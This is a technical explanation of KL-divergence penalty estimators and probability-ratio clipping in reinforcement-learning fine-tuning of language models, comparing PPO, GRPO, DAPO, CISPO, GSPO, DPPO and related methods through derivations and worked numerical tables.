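Shah and colleagues checked the bias of K1 and K3 on a two-parameter model that generates sequences of zeros and ones. The probability of a one at each step depends on how many ones came before. One parameter sets the general tendency to produce ones, and the other sets the influence of the count. A second model of the same kind serves as the reference. The models are small enough to compute the true gradient of the divergence over whole sequences, which is impossible for a language model, but each choice still affects later ones.

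They ran 200 trials for each configuration, sampling 1,000 sequences per trial, and compared the estimated gradients with the true one. Only K1 in the reward had consistently low bias, while K3 in the reward had the highest bias. K3 in the loss also had high bias and high variance. K1 in the loss had relatively low variance but was badly biased, as the theory predicts, because its expected gradient is zero and therefore misses the true gradient entirely.

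The test confirms the algebra for sequences, including the part about later tokens. But it measures error against the intended reverse KL, so a large error doesn't prove that K3 in the loss is a bad regulariser. The forward KL might itself be reasonable to minimise. The test left out K2 and involved no training. Shah and colleagues assess stability and accuracy separately, in their language-model runs.

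### Data from an older policy

The analysis so far assumes that samples come from the current policy. When a batch is used for several updates, the surrogate objective corrects for the older data by multiplying each advantage by the rollout ratio $\rho_t$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's K3 penalty lacks this weight.

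K1 in the loss pushes down every sampled token equally, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. These pushes cancel on average when the tokens come from the current policy. With tokens from an older policy, the omission prevents this cancellation, and the penalty moves the current policy away from the rollout policy. K2 in the loss also loses its correct gradient, although *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes its bias as generally smaller than that of the other two estimators.

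Zhang and colleagues propose replacing $K_3$ with $\rho_t K_3$ and differentiating the product. This repairs more than the mismatch in the data. The ratio contains the current policy, so it has a gradient of its own, equal to $\rho_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. By the product rule, the coefficient becomes

$$\rho_t\big(e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell\big) + \rho_t\big(1 - e^{-\ell}\big) = \rho_t\,\ell.$$

The ratio's gradient adds the term that automatic differentiation had left out, so the penalty's gradient becomes that of the intended reverse KL instead of the forward KL. The correction therefore changes the update even when every ratio equals 1.

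Liu and colleagues instead work out the coefficient that an estimator produces in the loss. They then treat it as a constant, like an advantage, and multiply it by the ratio, applying PPO's clipping. For K2 this gives $\rho_t\,\ell$ before clipping, the same as Zhang and colleagues' correction. For K3 it gives $\rho_t(1 - e^{-\ell})$, which accounts for the older data but keeps the forward KL.

Suppose the rollout policy gave a token probability 0.10, the current policy gives it 0.12, and the reference model gives it 0.05. GRPO's coefficient is 0.58. Multiplying this coefficient by the rollout ratio of 1.2, without differentiating the ratio, raises it to 0.70. Differentiating the ratio-weighted K3 estimator instead gives 1.05. Of the 0.47 shortfall in GRPO's coefficient, the missing ratio accounts for 0.12 and the wrong divergence for 0.35. The wrong divergence will typically account for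 more of the shortfall while the rollout ratio stays near 1 and the current policy is far from the reference model.

Neither correction accounts for the contexts having been sampled from the older policy, and the surrogate doesn't either. An exact correction would multiply by the ratios of all the tokens in the response, but Shah and colleagues note that this product becomes very noisy for long responses. They conclude that none of the configurations they studied is unbiased for whole responses when the data come from an older policy.

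Some fixes change only the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes an estimator called K3+, which keeps K3's value for monitoring but uses K2's gradient for optimisation. As of November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, reported that nearly every GRPO implementation still used the biased form of K3 in the loss and that libraries had not yet adopted the weighted correction. It recommended putting the KL penalty in the reward until they do.

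## Theory of clipping: a gate that switches token updates off

Clipping multiplies each token's contribution to the policy gradient by 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the token's advantage and on the rollout ratio. The KL penalty instead adjusts the advantage itself, by an amount that grows with drift from the reference model. Because the ratio measures relative change, clipping treats rare and common tokens very differently, and several replacements proposed since 2025 try to correct this.

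### The gradient as a product of four factors

For one token, the clipped objective is the smaller of $\rho_t A_t$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t$. Inside the range the two products are equal. Outside it, the clip function returns a constant, so if the clipped product is the smaller one, the derivative is zero. If the unclipped product is smaller, the derivative is $A_t\nabla\rho_t$. The rollout policy is fixed, so $\nabla\rho_t = \rho_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$. One formula covers both outcomes:

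$$\nabla L_t = M_t\;\rho_t\;A_t\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t), \qquad M_t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The last two factors are the ordinary policy gradient. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the data having been sampled from an older policy, and $M_t$ is the gate. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes one factor at a time. In most of its runs, stability depended on the gate and hardly on the ratio.

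The table gives the product $M_t\rho_t A_t$ for advantages of +1 and −1 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Advantage | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 (gate closed) |
| −1 | 0 (gate closed) | −1.1 | −1.3 |

A positive advantage pushes a token's probability up, and the gate closes only if that probability is already more than 20% above its rollout value. A negative advantage pushes the probability down, and the gate closes only if the probability is already more than 20% below that value. In the other two corners of the table, the probability has moved opposite to the advantage's push since the rollout, so the update would bring it back towards its rollout value. The gate stays open in those cases, however far the ratio is from 1.

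Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the gate in one line:

$$M_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\,A_t(\rho_t - 1) \le 0 \ \text{ or } \ |\rho_t - 1| \le \varepsilon\,\big].$$

The first condition tests direction and the second tests distance. An update passes if it satisfies either one.

The direction test comes from taking the minimum. If PPO used the clipped product alone, a token with advantage +1 and ratio 0.7 would contribute the constant 0.8, leaving no gradient to raise the token's probability again. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version on control tasks in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly. Schulman and colleagues gave a different reason for the minimum, which is that it makes the objective a pessimistic bound on the unclipped surrogate. The minimum ignores a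 change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

While the gate is open, the ratio weights each token's update. Among tokens with positive advantage, one that has risen to 1.19 times its rollout probability gets a weight of 1.19, and one that has fallen to half gets 0.5. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that this creates a self-reinforcing loop, because tokens that have already risen get larger weights than those that lag behind. But correcting for old data requires these weights, since the current policy would sample the lagging token only half as often as the rollout policy did. The weights are unbiased for the next-token choice at any single update, so the objection is about how learning unfolds over several updates.

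### When the gate can close

On the first update of a batch, every ratio is 1, so every gate is open. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at that point. Clipping therefore does not limit the first step, whose size depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and any gradient-norm clipping. If that step takes a token's ratio from 1 to 1.5, the gate can only stop later updates from pushing it higher.

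In fully on-policy training, every update is the first on its batch, so the ratio is 1 and clipping never switches off a token's update, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The policy can still drift far over hundreds of batches, because the ratio returns to 1 each time the rollout policy is replaced.

The exception is the numerical mismatch between the generation and training programs. Training code often avoids it by recomputing the rollout policy's probabilities with the training program before the first update. If the code instead uses the probabilities recorded during generation, some gates can close immediately, partly because of rounding error. This happens mostly on low-probability tokens, where Qi and colleagues found the ratio most volatile.

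When a batch is divided into minibatches and used once, as in the InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1 schemes described earlier, each token has only one chance to contribute. Before a token in the last minibatch gets that chance, updates on other responses may already have moved its ratio outside the range. If this closes its gate, the token contributes nothing. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained with 16 updates per batch, describes this happening to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". The base model rarely wrote them, their ratios rose sharply, and after the first update they dropped out of the gradient.

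### A closed gate doesn't hold the ratio in place

Once a token passes the clipping limit, it contributes nothing to the surrogate gradient, so clipping stops the token's own update without reversing it. The KL penalty can reverse an update. In the earlier example, with an advantage of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.05$, the update for a correct response reversed once its reference log-ratio passed 10.

A token's probability can continue to change after its gate closes, because all tokens share the same parameters. Suppose the rollout policy starts a response with "We" 40% of the time and the current policy does so 52% of the time, a ratio of 1.3. A correct response beginning with "We" has a closed gate at that token. In the same minibatch, an incorrect response begins with "The", which has a probability of 30% under the current policy, and its gate is open. The optimiser lowers the probability of "The",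 and most of what "The" loses goes to "We". The ratio for "We" then rises above 1.3, even though the correct response's update at that token was blocked. If another response begins with "We" and is incorrect, its gate is open at the same ratio, and its update lowers the probability of "We".

Wang and colleagues prove the general version. When a token's gate is closed, a small enough step still moves its ratio further out whenever

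$$\big\langle \nabla \hat L,\ \nabla\rho_t \big\rangle\, A_t > 0,$$

where $\nabla \hat L$ is the gradient summed over the whole minibatch. In words, the other samples' combined update happens to point the way the blocked one would have pointed. This is likely when samples resemble each other, and an optimiser with momentum can cause the same effect by carrying over earlier gradients. In a count over a million samples from simulated control tasks, the condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. Ratios above 4 appeared on almost all the tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. Those policies were small networks choosing movements, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of network.

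The proposed fix, called rollback, replaces the flat part of the objective with a slope in the opposite direction, which pushes tokens beyond the limit back toward it. A second change replaces the ratio test with a test on the KL divergence between the two policies, because bounding the sampled token's ratio doesn't limit changes to other tokens' probabilities. Suppose three tokens have rollout probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.5, 0.001 and 0.499. The first token's ratio is exactly 1, so when that token is sampled, the ratio shows no change even though about 40% of the probability has moved from the second token to the third. The KL divergence from rollout to current policy grows without bound as the second token's current probability approaches zero.

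### The bias by token probability

Clipping the ratio limits the relative change in a token's probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gate for a promoted token closes once its probability has risen by a fifth from its rollout value. *DAPO* (2025) gives the examples of a token at 0.01, which reaches its limit at 0.012, and a token at 0.9, which would have to reach an impossible 1.08. The upper limit therefore never closes the gate for a token whose rollout probability is above about 0.83. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) made the same point before anyone applied PPO to large language models: a constant range permits a change proportional to the old probability, which hampers exploration when good actions start out unlikely.

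Qi and colleagues show that the clipping rule can rank two changes in the wrong order, for example when one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and another's falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Current probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.808 |
| Further update in the same direction at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Blocked | Allowed |
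| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence, rollout to current | 0.0095 | 0.181 |

The KL figures assume that the other tokens in each context keep their relative proportions. By either measure, the change that PPO allows is about 19 times as large as the one it blocks. If the common token's probability had fallen slightly further, to 0.79, its ratio would have been 0.798 and the gate would have closed. Clipping does therefore limit common tokens, but only after a fifth of all the probability in that context has moved.

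Rare tokens also reach the limit more easily, because the same small change in a token's logit (the score that the network outputs before converting scores into probabilities) changes its ratio more if the token is rare. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so a very rare token's log-probability moves about 100 times as far as that of a token with probability 0.99.

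Measurements from training agree with this. In the DAPO runs, tokens blocked at the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2. Qi and colleagues found that blocked tokens mostly had probabilities under 0.15 and often came from contexts where the model was uncertain about the next token. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that extreme ratios in either direction occur mainly for low-probability tokens. This affects exploration because raising the probability of an unlikely token tends to spread the distribution out, and a fixed clipping range blocks many of these increases.

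### The ratio test as an estimate of total variation distance

In a single context, the total variation distance that appeared in the trust-region bound is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\big|\pi_\theta(y\mid s) - \pi_{\text{roll}}(y\mid s)\big|.$$

It equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Factoring the rollout probability out of each term turns the sum into an average over sampled tokens:

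$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{roll}}(y\mid s)\left|\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{roll}}(y\mid s)} - 1\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{roll}}}\big[\,|\rho - 1|\,\big].$$

So $|\rho_t - 1|/2$, computed from a single sample, is an unbiased estimate of the distance. PPO's distance test, $|\rho_t - 1| \le 0.2$, checks whether that estimate is at most 0.1.

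An average over many samples would be a sensible test, but an estimate from one sample can be far off. Suppose three tokens have rollout probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the current policy gives them 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The true distance is 0.02. Nine times in ten, the sample is the first token, whose ratio is 1, and the estimate is 0. Nine times in a hundred, it is the second, with a ratio of 0.78 and an estimate of 0.11. Once in a hundred, it is the third, with a ratio of 3 and an estimate of 1, which is fifty times the true distance. These estimates average to the correct value, $0.09 \times 0.11 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.02$. Although the policy is well within the nominal limit of 0.1, PPO would still block an update that further lowers the second token's probability or further raises the third's.

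Few samples would help in practice, because the model rarely sees the same context twice in a long response. Better estimates have to come from the probabilities of tokens the model didn't sample. Both programs already compute these probabilities but may not store them.

### Large ratios with negative advantages

When the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, the weight has no upper limit (see the first table). If a bad token has become more likely since the batch was sampled, sharply reducing its probability is reasonable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio may be large for reasons unrelated to learning.

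The main example is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through a few subnetworks chosen from many. A tiny numerical difference between the generation and training programs can change which subnetworks are chosen, and with them the token's probability. If the generation program gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. If the advantage is positive, the gate closes and the error does no harm. If the advantage is −0.5, PPO leaves the gate open because the update would move the ratio back toward 1. The token then enters the gradient with a coefficient of −450, while neighbouring tokens have coefficients near −0.5.

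Discarding every token whose ratio is extreme in either direction removes the large gradient, but Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't restore the theoretical guarantee of improvement. The guarantee depends on how far apart the two policies are, and leaving terms out of the gradient doesn't bring them closer. The later tokens in the response also come from contexts that one of the policies might rarely have produced.

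Trust Region Masking therefore discards whole responses. For each token, the training code computes the KL divergence from the rollout policy to the current policy over the full vocabulary. If the largest value in a response exceeds a limit, none of that response's tokens contribute to the gradient. The test does not depend on the sign of the advantage, so it also removes corrective updates.

The theory behind the mask is weaker than its name suggests. For a 4,096-token response with a maximum divergence of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677, for a reward that can't exceed 1. The tightest of the new bounds, which makes further assumptions about how far whole responses diverge, is 4.1. Even then, the guarantee would apply only if the surrogate predicted a gain of more than four times the maximum reward. The guarantee also requires the divergence limit to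 hold in every context that the policies can reach. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if this were true, the mask would have nothing to remove. They consider masking useful because a low acceptance rate shows that the condition has failed, and because masking keeps very noisy responses out of the gradient.

Whole-response masking is more likely to discard long responses. If each token independently had one chance in 10,000 of exceeding the limit, the rule would discard about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

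### Unequal and adaptive bounds

The smallest change to the gate is to give it a different limit on each side. DAPO uses $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and $1 + 0.28 = 1.28$, a setting called Clip-Higher. The upper limit affects only tokens with positive advantage, so raising it lets their probabilities increase further without changing the updates for tokens with negative advantage. DAPO's developers raised it to stop the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. They kept the lower limit at 0.8 because they expected that reducing it would let training drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

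The extra room is small in absolute terms for low-probability tokens, which it was mainly meant to help. A token with a rollout probability of 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 before its gate closes, up from 0.012. The limit is still proportional to the rollout probability, so the bias described above remains.

Before each update, BAPO sets both clipping limits low, then raises them in small steps until tokens with positive advantage account for a chosen share of the objective. Raising the upper limit allows more updates that increase a token's probability, while raising the lower limit blocks more updates that decrease it. Xi and colleagues had found that negative-advantage tokens dominated the gradient, partly because models write longer responses to questions they get wrong. The adjustment addresses that imbalance across the batch, but each update still applies the same range to rare and common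 tokens.

### Clipping the weight and keeping the gradient

CISPO, introduced in *MiniMax-M1*, removes the gate. Its objective for one token is

$$\mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\;A_t\;\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The clip function looks the same as PPO's, but its position changes what it does. In PPO the optimiser differentiates the clipped ratio, so a constant value means no gradient. In CISPO the optimiser differentiates the log-probability, and the clipped ratio only scales the result. The MiniMax developers set no effective lower limit, so the coefficient is $\min(\rho_t, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_t$.

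Words like "Wait" therefore stay in the gradient after their ratios rise. The cap applies to both signs of advantage, so with a cap of 2, for example, the mismatched token with a ratio of 900 would get a weight of 2. *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges that this slightly biases the gradient. The method also has no stopping rule, so it keeps pushing up a token with positive advantage at the full capped weight, however far the token has moved. Qi and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring the trust region altogether, and it was among the methods that collapsed in their tests. MiniMax still used CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), so large runs have worked with it.

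Other designs fall between a gate and a cap. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a soft gate that gives a token the most influence at a ratio of 1 and smoothly reduces it as the ratio moves away in either direction. The decline can be steeper for negative advantages, because lowering one token's probability raises the probability of many others that may be irrelevant.

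### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward. A reward for a correct answer belongs to the whole response, so their method, GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \big(\rho_{i,1}\,\rho_{i,2}\cdots\rho_{i,n}\big)^{1/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, so $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. PPO's gate then applies to $s_i$, with the same rules for positive and negative advantages. A closed gate removes the entire response from the update, while an open one gives every token the same weight, $s_i A_i$. Under GRPO, the weights within one response can range from near 0 to $1+\varepsilon$ for positive advantages, and from $1-\varepsilon$ with no upper limit for negative ones. Zheng and colleagues regard this variation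 as noise that accumulates over long responses.

Averaging makes $s_i$ much less variable than a single token's ratio, so the limits have to be far narrower. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. Under the upper limit, a 1,000-token response can become about 1.5 times as likely (a total log-ratio of 0.4), and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely. Even so, GSPO blocked roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in their runs.

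The argument for GSPO is partly about importance sampling, which reweights old samples to estimate an average under a new distribution. Zheng and colleagues say that a weight based on one sampled token can't correct a distribution. That is true for any single context, although the errors average out over many tokens. GSPO's weight isn't an exact correction either. The correct weight for the response above would be 1.5, but GSPO uses 1.0004. With limits this narrow, the weight is so close to 1 that it barely changes the update, so the gate must account for nearly all of the method's effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the weight and keeping the response-level gate, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

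GSPO still has the bias related to token probability, because it averages the logarithms of the token ratios. In an otherwise unchanged 1,000-token response, the rare token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises $s_i$ to 1.0046, which is enough to block the update from the entire response if its advantage is positive. The common token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 lowers $s_i$ only to 0.9998, which is within the limits. Increases and decreases can also cancel, so a response with large changes at many tokens may have a ratio close to 1.

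### Gates based on divergence

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), proposed by Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's direction test but replaces its distance test. It switches off a sampled token's update when the update would move the token's ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the two policies in that context exceeds a limit $\delta$.

Computing that divergence over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so Qi and colleagues offer two approximations. The binary version separates the sampled token from the rest of the vocabulary, so its total variation distance is the absolute change in that token's probability, $|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{roll}}(y_t\mid s_t)|$. The top-K version keeps the K most likely tokens (20 in their tests) and the sampled token separate, and groups the rest. Both are lower bounds on the true divergence, because probability changes within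 a group can cancel out but grouping can't add any. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, sampling the first token gives a binary distance of 0, while the top-K version gives the full 0.4.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the binary rule as a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the relative change. The rule is equivalent to a ratio range of $1 \pm \delta/\pi_{\text{roll}}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a token with a rollout probability of 0.01 can rise to 11 times that probability, and a token at 0.9 can fall by only 11%. *BandPO* (2026) explicitly converts a divergence limit into a clipping range for each token based on its probability.

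The rules give very different coefficients to the two tokens from Qi and colleagues' example, with advantages of +1 for the rare token and −1 for the common one. The CISPO cap and DPPO limit are illustrative values, and the GSPO row assumes a 1,000-token response with no other changes.

| Rule | Rare token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Common token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0 | −0.81 |
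| DAPO, 0.2 and 0.28 | 0 | −0.81 |
| CISPO, weight capped at 2 | +2 | −0.81 |
| GSPO | 0 for the whole response | −1.00 |
| DPPO, change limited to 0.1 | +100 | 0 |
| Trust Region Masking, KL limited to 0.05 | +100 | 0 for the whole response |

DPPO reverses PPO's decision on both tokens. The coefficient is +100 because DPPO still weights the update by the ratio after opening the gate. The rollout policy samples such a token only once in 10,000 times, so its average contribution is modest but comes in rare, large updates. Qi and colleagues considered capping the weight but advise against it, because the cap mostly affects rare tokens and brings back the bias in another form.

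DPPO still takes the direction test from PPO, and Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, show that this can point the wrong way. Raising one token lowers others, so the effect on the divergence depends on the whole distribution. For a sampled token $k$ with positive advantage, the KL divergence from the rollout policy to the current one changes at a rate proportional to

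$$\big(\pi_k - \mu_k\big) - \sum_i \pi_i\big(\pi_i - \mu_i\big),$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\mu_i$ are token $i$'s current and rollout probabilities. PPO's direction test uses only the sign of the first bracket.

Suppose the probabilities of three tokens have changed from 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 under the rollout policy to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 under the current one, and the batch contains the second token with a positive advantage. Its ratio is 1.2, so PPO's test treats a further increase as a move away from the rollout policy. But the formula gives $0.02 - 0.217 = -0.197$, so the divergence would fall, because most of the probability the second token gains would come from the first, which is far above its rollout value. If the divergence exceeded its limit, DPPO would block this update even though it would reduce the divergence. PPO's direction test never blocks an update that moves the sampled token's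 ratio back toward 1, but it can block one that moves the whole distribution closer to the rollout policy. Zhou and colleagues replace this test with the sign of the full expression, estimated from the most likely tokens. The sign predicts only the effect of a small step on one token, and updates from other tokens in the minibatch can still reverse that effect.

The token-level gates described so far apply the same limit at every position in a response. Mao and colleagues point out that a change at an early token alters the context for every token after it. Their bound on the surrogate's error weights each token's divergence in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. In a 1,000-token response, the first token's divergence therefore counts about ten times as much as the 900th's. Their method, CPPO, starts with a strict limit and relaxes it over the response. It also caps the weighted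 average divergence of the tokens so far, so drift in earlier tokens can tighten the limit on a later one even if the later token's own distribution has barely changed.

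## The two effects worked through in one example

Suppose a model's whole response is one token, chosen from three. The reference model gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Token 3 earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training starts from the reference model. Each token has its own logit, so the tokens affect each other only because their probabilities must sum to one. Below, $q$ is the current probability of token 3.

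### The KL penalty alone

The optimum derived earlier multiplies the reference odds of the rewarded token by $e^{1/\beta}$. Here the reference odds are 1 to 99, so

$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{99}.$$

| $\beta$ | $e^{1/\beta}$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.846 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.364 | 0.036 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.995 |

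Training longer doesn't change these figures. At $\beta = 0.2$ and $q = 0.60$, token 3 has a reward of 1 and a penalty of $0.2\ln 60 = 0.819$, so its net reward is 0.181. Token 1 has a reward of 0, but its penalty is negative because it is now less likely than under the reference model, and its net reward is also 0.181. The same is true of token 2. Since all three net rewards are equal, the expected update moves no probability between the tokens. If $q$ rises to 0.70, the net reward is 0.150 for token 3 and 0.239 for the other two, so the next update lowers $q$.

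The result is very sensitive to $\beta$. Token 3's probability passes 0.5 once $\beta$ falls below $1/\ln 99$, or about 0.22, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty hardly restrains it. The penalty also doesn't limit how far a single update can move the policy. Its gradient is zero at the reference model, so one large update could move $q$ from 0.01 to 0.9, and only later updates would pull it back.

### Clipping alone

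With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, token 3's own update switches off once $q$ is 20% above its value when the batch was written. If every batch takes $q$ exactly to that limit, then after $n$ batches

$$q_n = 0.01 \times 1.2^n.$$

This gives $q = 0.012$ after one batch, 0.46 after 21 and 0.55 after 22. After 25 batches $q$ is 0.95, and from there the upper limit on $q$ is above 1, so it no longer restricts increases. The only optimum is $q = 1, as it would be without clipping. With DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 on the probability ratio, $q$ passes 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22.

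Real training can be slower than this. If the steps are small, the ratio never reaches 1.2. The batch also has to contain token 3, and a group of eight responses has only an 8% chance of that at the start. If none of the eight contains it, all their rewards are zero and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

Training can also be faster, because tokens 1 and 2 have negative advantages, and lowering them raises token 3 even after its own gate has closed. The push that remains after token 3's gate closes is $q$ times the full push, where $q$ is the value when the batch was written. That is 1% of the full push in the first batch and 40% in a batch written at $q = 0.4$. Tokens 1 and 2 keep contributing until each has lost a fifth of its own probability. If both fell to that limit together, $q$ would reach 0.208 in the first batch and pass 0.5 in the fourth.

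A single step can also overshoot, because the gate depends only on the ratio before the step. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios as high as 4.5 and as low as 0.007 on a simulated walking robot, with a clip range of 0.1. The ratios kept growing as the optimiser made more passes over each batch. If token 3's probability grew by a factor of 4.5 per batch, it would pass 0.5 in three batches.

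In a language model, shared parameters and the optimiser's momentum can also move $q$ while its gate is closed, an effect Wang and colleagues described in control networks. With the Adam optimiser's usual settings, if every gradient became zero, the next step would still be about 90% as large as the last. Adam also rescales gradients by their recent size. In their study of whether the importance ratio is necessary, Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the size of an update largely insensitive to the size of the gradient. Removing some tokens from the gradient therefore may not shorten the step in proportion.

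### Update coefficients at three moments

Now switch on both devices, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The advantage is the reward minus the rollout policy's average reward, without division by a standard deviation. The KL penalty is in the loss, with the correct gradient and the rollout-ratio weight. Each sampled token then contributes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ times

$$M\rho A \;-\; \beta\rho\,(\ell - \mathrm{KL}),$$

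where subtracting the average penalty, KL, leaves the expected update unchanged.

| Moment | Token | Current probability | Rollout ratio | Reward term | KL term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update of the run | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.010 | 0 | −0.010 |
| | 2 | 0.09 | 1 | −0.010 | 0 | −0.010 |
| | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | +0.990 | 0 | +0.990 |
| Later update, same batch | 1 | 0.887 | 0.986 | −0.010 | +0.003 | −0.007 |
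| | 2 | 0.100 | 1.11 | −0.011 | −0.023 | −0.034 |
| | 3 | 0.013 | 1.30 | 0 (gate closed) | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| First update of a later batch | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | −0.500 | +0.462 | −0.038 |
| | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.500 | +0.441 | −0.060 |
| | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.500 | −0.460 | +0.041 |

At the first update, neither the KL penalty nor clipping has any effect, because all three policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and every log-ratio is 0. Token 3 also gets its largest coefficient at this update.

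Later in the same batch, token 3 has passed its clipping limit. Its reward term would have been 1.3 × 0.99, or +1.29, but clipping removes it entirely. The KL term is still small, but with no reward term opposing it, it lowers token 3's probability. Token 2 has become more likely even though it received no reward. Token 1 appears ten times as often as token 2 in the batch, so it is pushed down ten times as often, and token 2 gains some of the probability that token 1 loses. The KL term also counteracts this change.

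By the first update of the later batch, token 3 is fifty times as likely as at the start. This increase does not affect clipping, because the new rollout policy already includes it. The KL term cancels more than nine-tenths of the reward term, so token 3's coefficient is +0.04. With clipping alone, it would be +0.5.

### The same penalty in the reward

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that a KL penalty in the reward is part of the advantage, which the clipping gate multiplies. Training code computes this penalty once, when it writes the batch. Every log-ratio in the example's first batch is 0 at that point, so the penalty has no effect until the second batch. Token 3's coefficient at the example's second moment is therefore 0 instead of −0.068.

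In the later batch the two placements agree at the first update but separate as token 3 approaches its limit of 0.60.

| Token 3's coefficient, later batch | KL in the loss | KL in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| First update, $q = 0.50$ | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| At the limit, $q = 0.60$ | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Just past the limit | −0.48 | 0 |

With the penalty in the loss, closing the gate removes the reward term of +0.60 and leaves the KL term of −0.48. The mild upward push on the token becomes a strong downward push, even though the token's optimal probability under the penalised objective is 0.60. With the penalty in the reward, closing the gate removes both terms, so the token gets no push. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the gradient of GRPO's objective, in which the gate applies only to the reward term, as in the middle column. GRPO's K3 formula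 makes the change in push smaller because it pulls promoted tokens down less strongly.

A penalty in the reward can also change which clipping limit applies. Suppose a batch is sampled at $q = 0.70$, above the optimum. Token 3's penalised reward is then below average, so its advantage is negative even though it is the right answer. Clipping therefore removes the token's gradient once its ratio falls below 0.8, rather than once it rises above 1.2, which limits how fast the penalty can bring $q$ back down to the optimum.

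### Advantage normalisation

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that a penalty in the reward separates out cleanly if the advantage is linear in the reward. GRPO's advantage isn't linear because it is divided by the group's standard deviation. For the first update of the later batch, assuming large groups, this division changes token 3's coefficient as follows.

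| | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| KL in the reward | +0.04 | +0.99 |
| KL in the loss | +0.04 | +0.54 |

The jump to +0.99 is the amplification of small reward differences described earlier. The sign doesn't change, so the balance point is still $q = 0.60$. But the updates don't shrink as the policy approaches that point, and the policy is liable to overshoot it and reverse direction.

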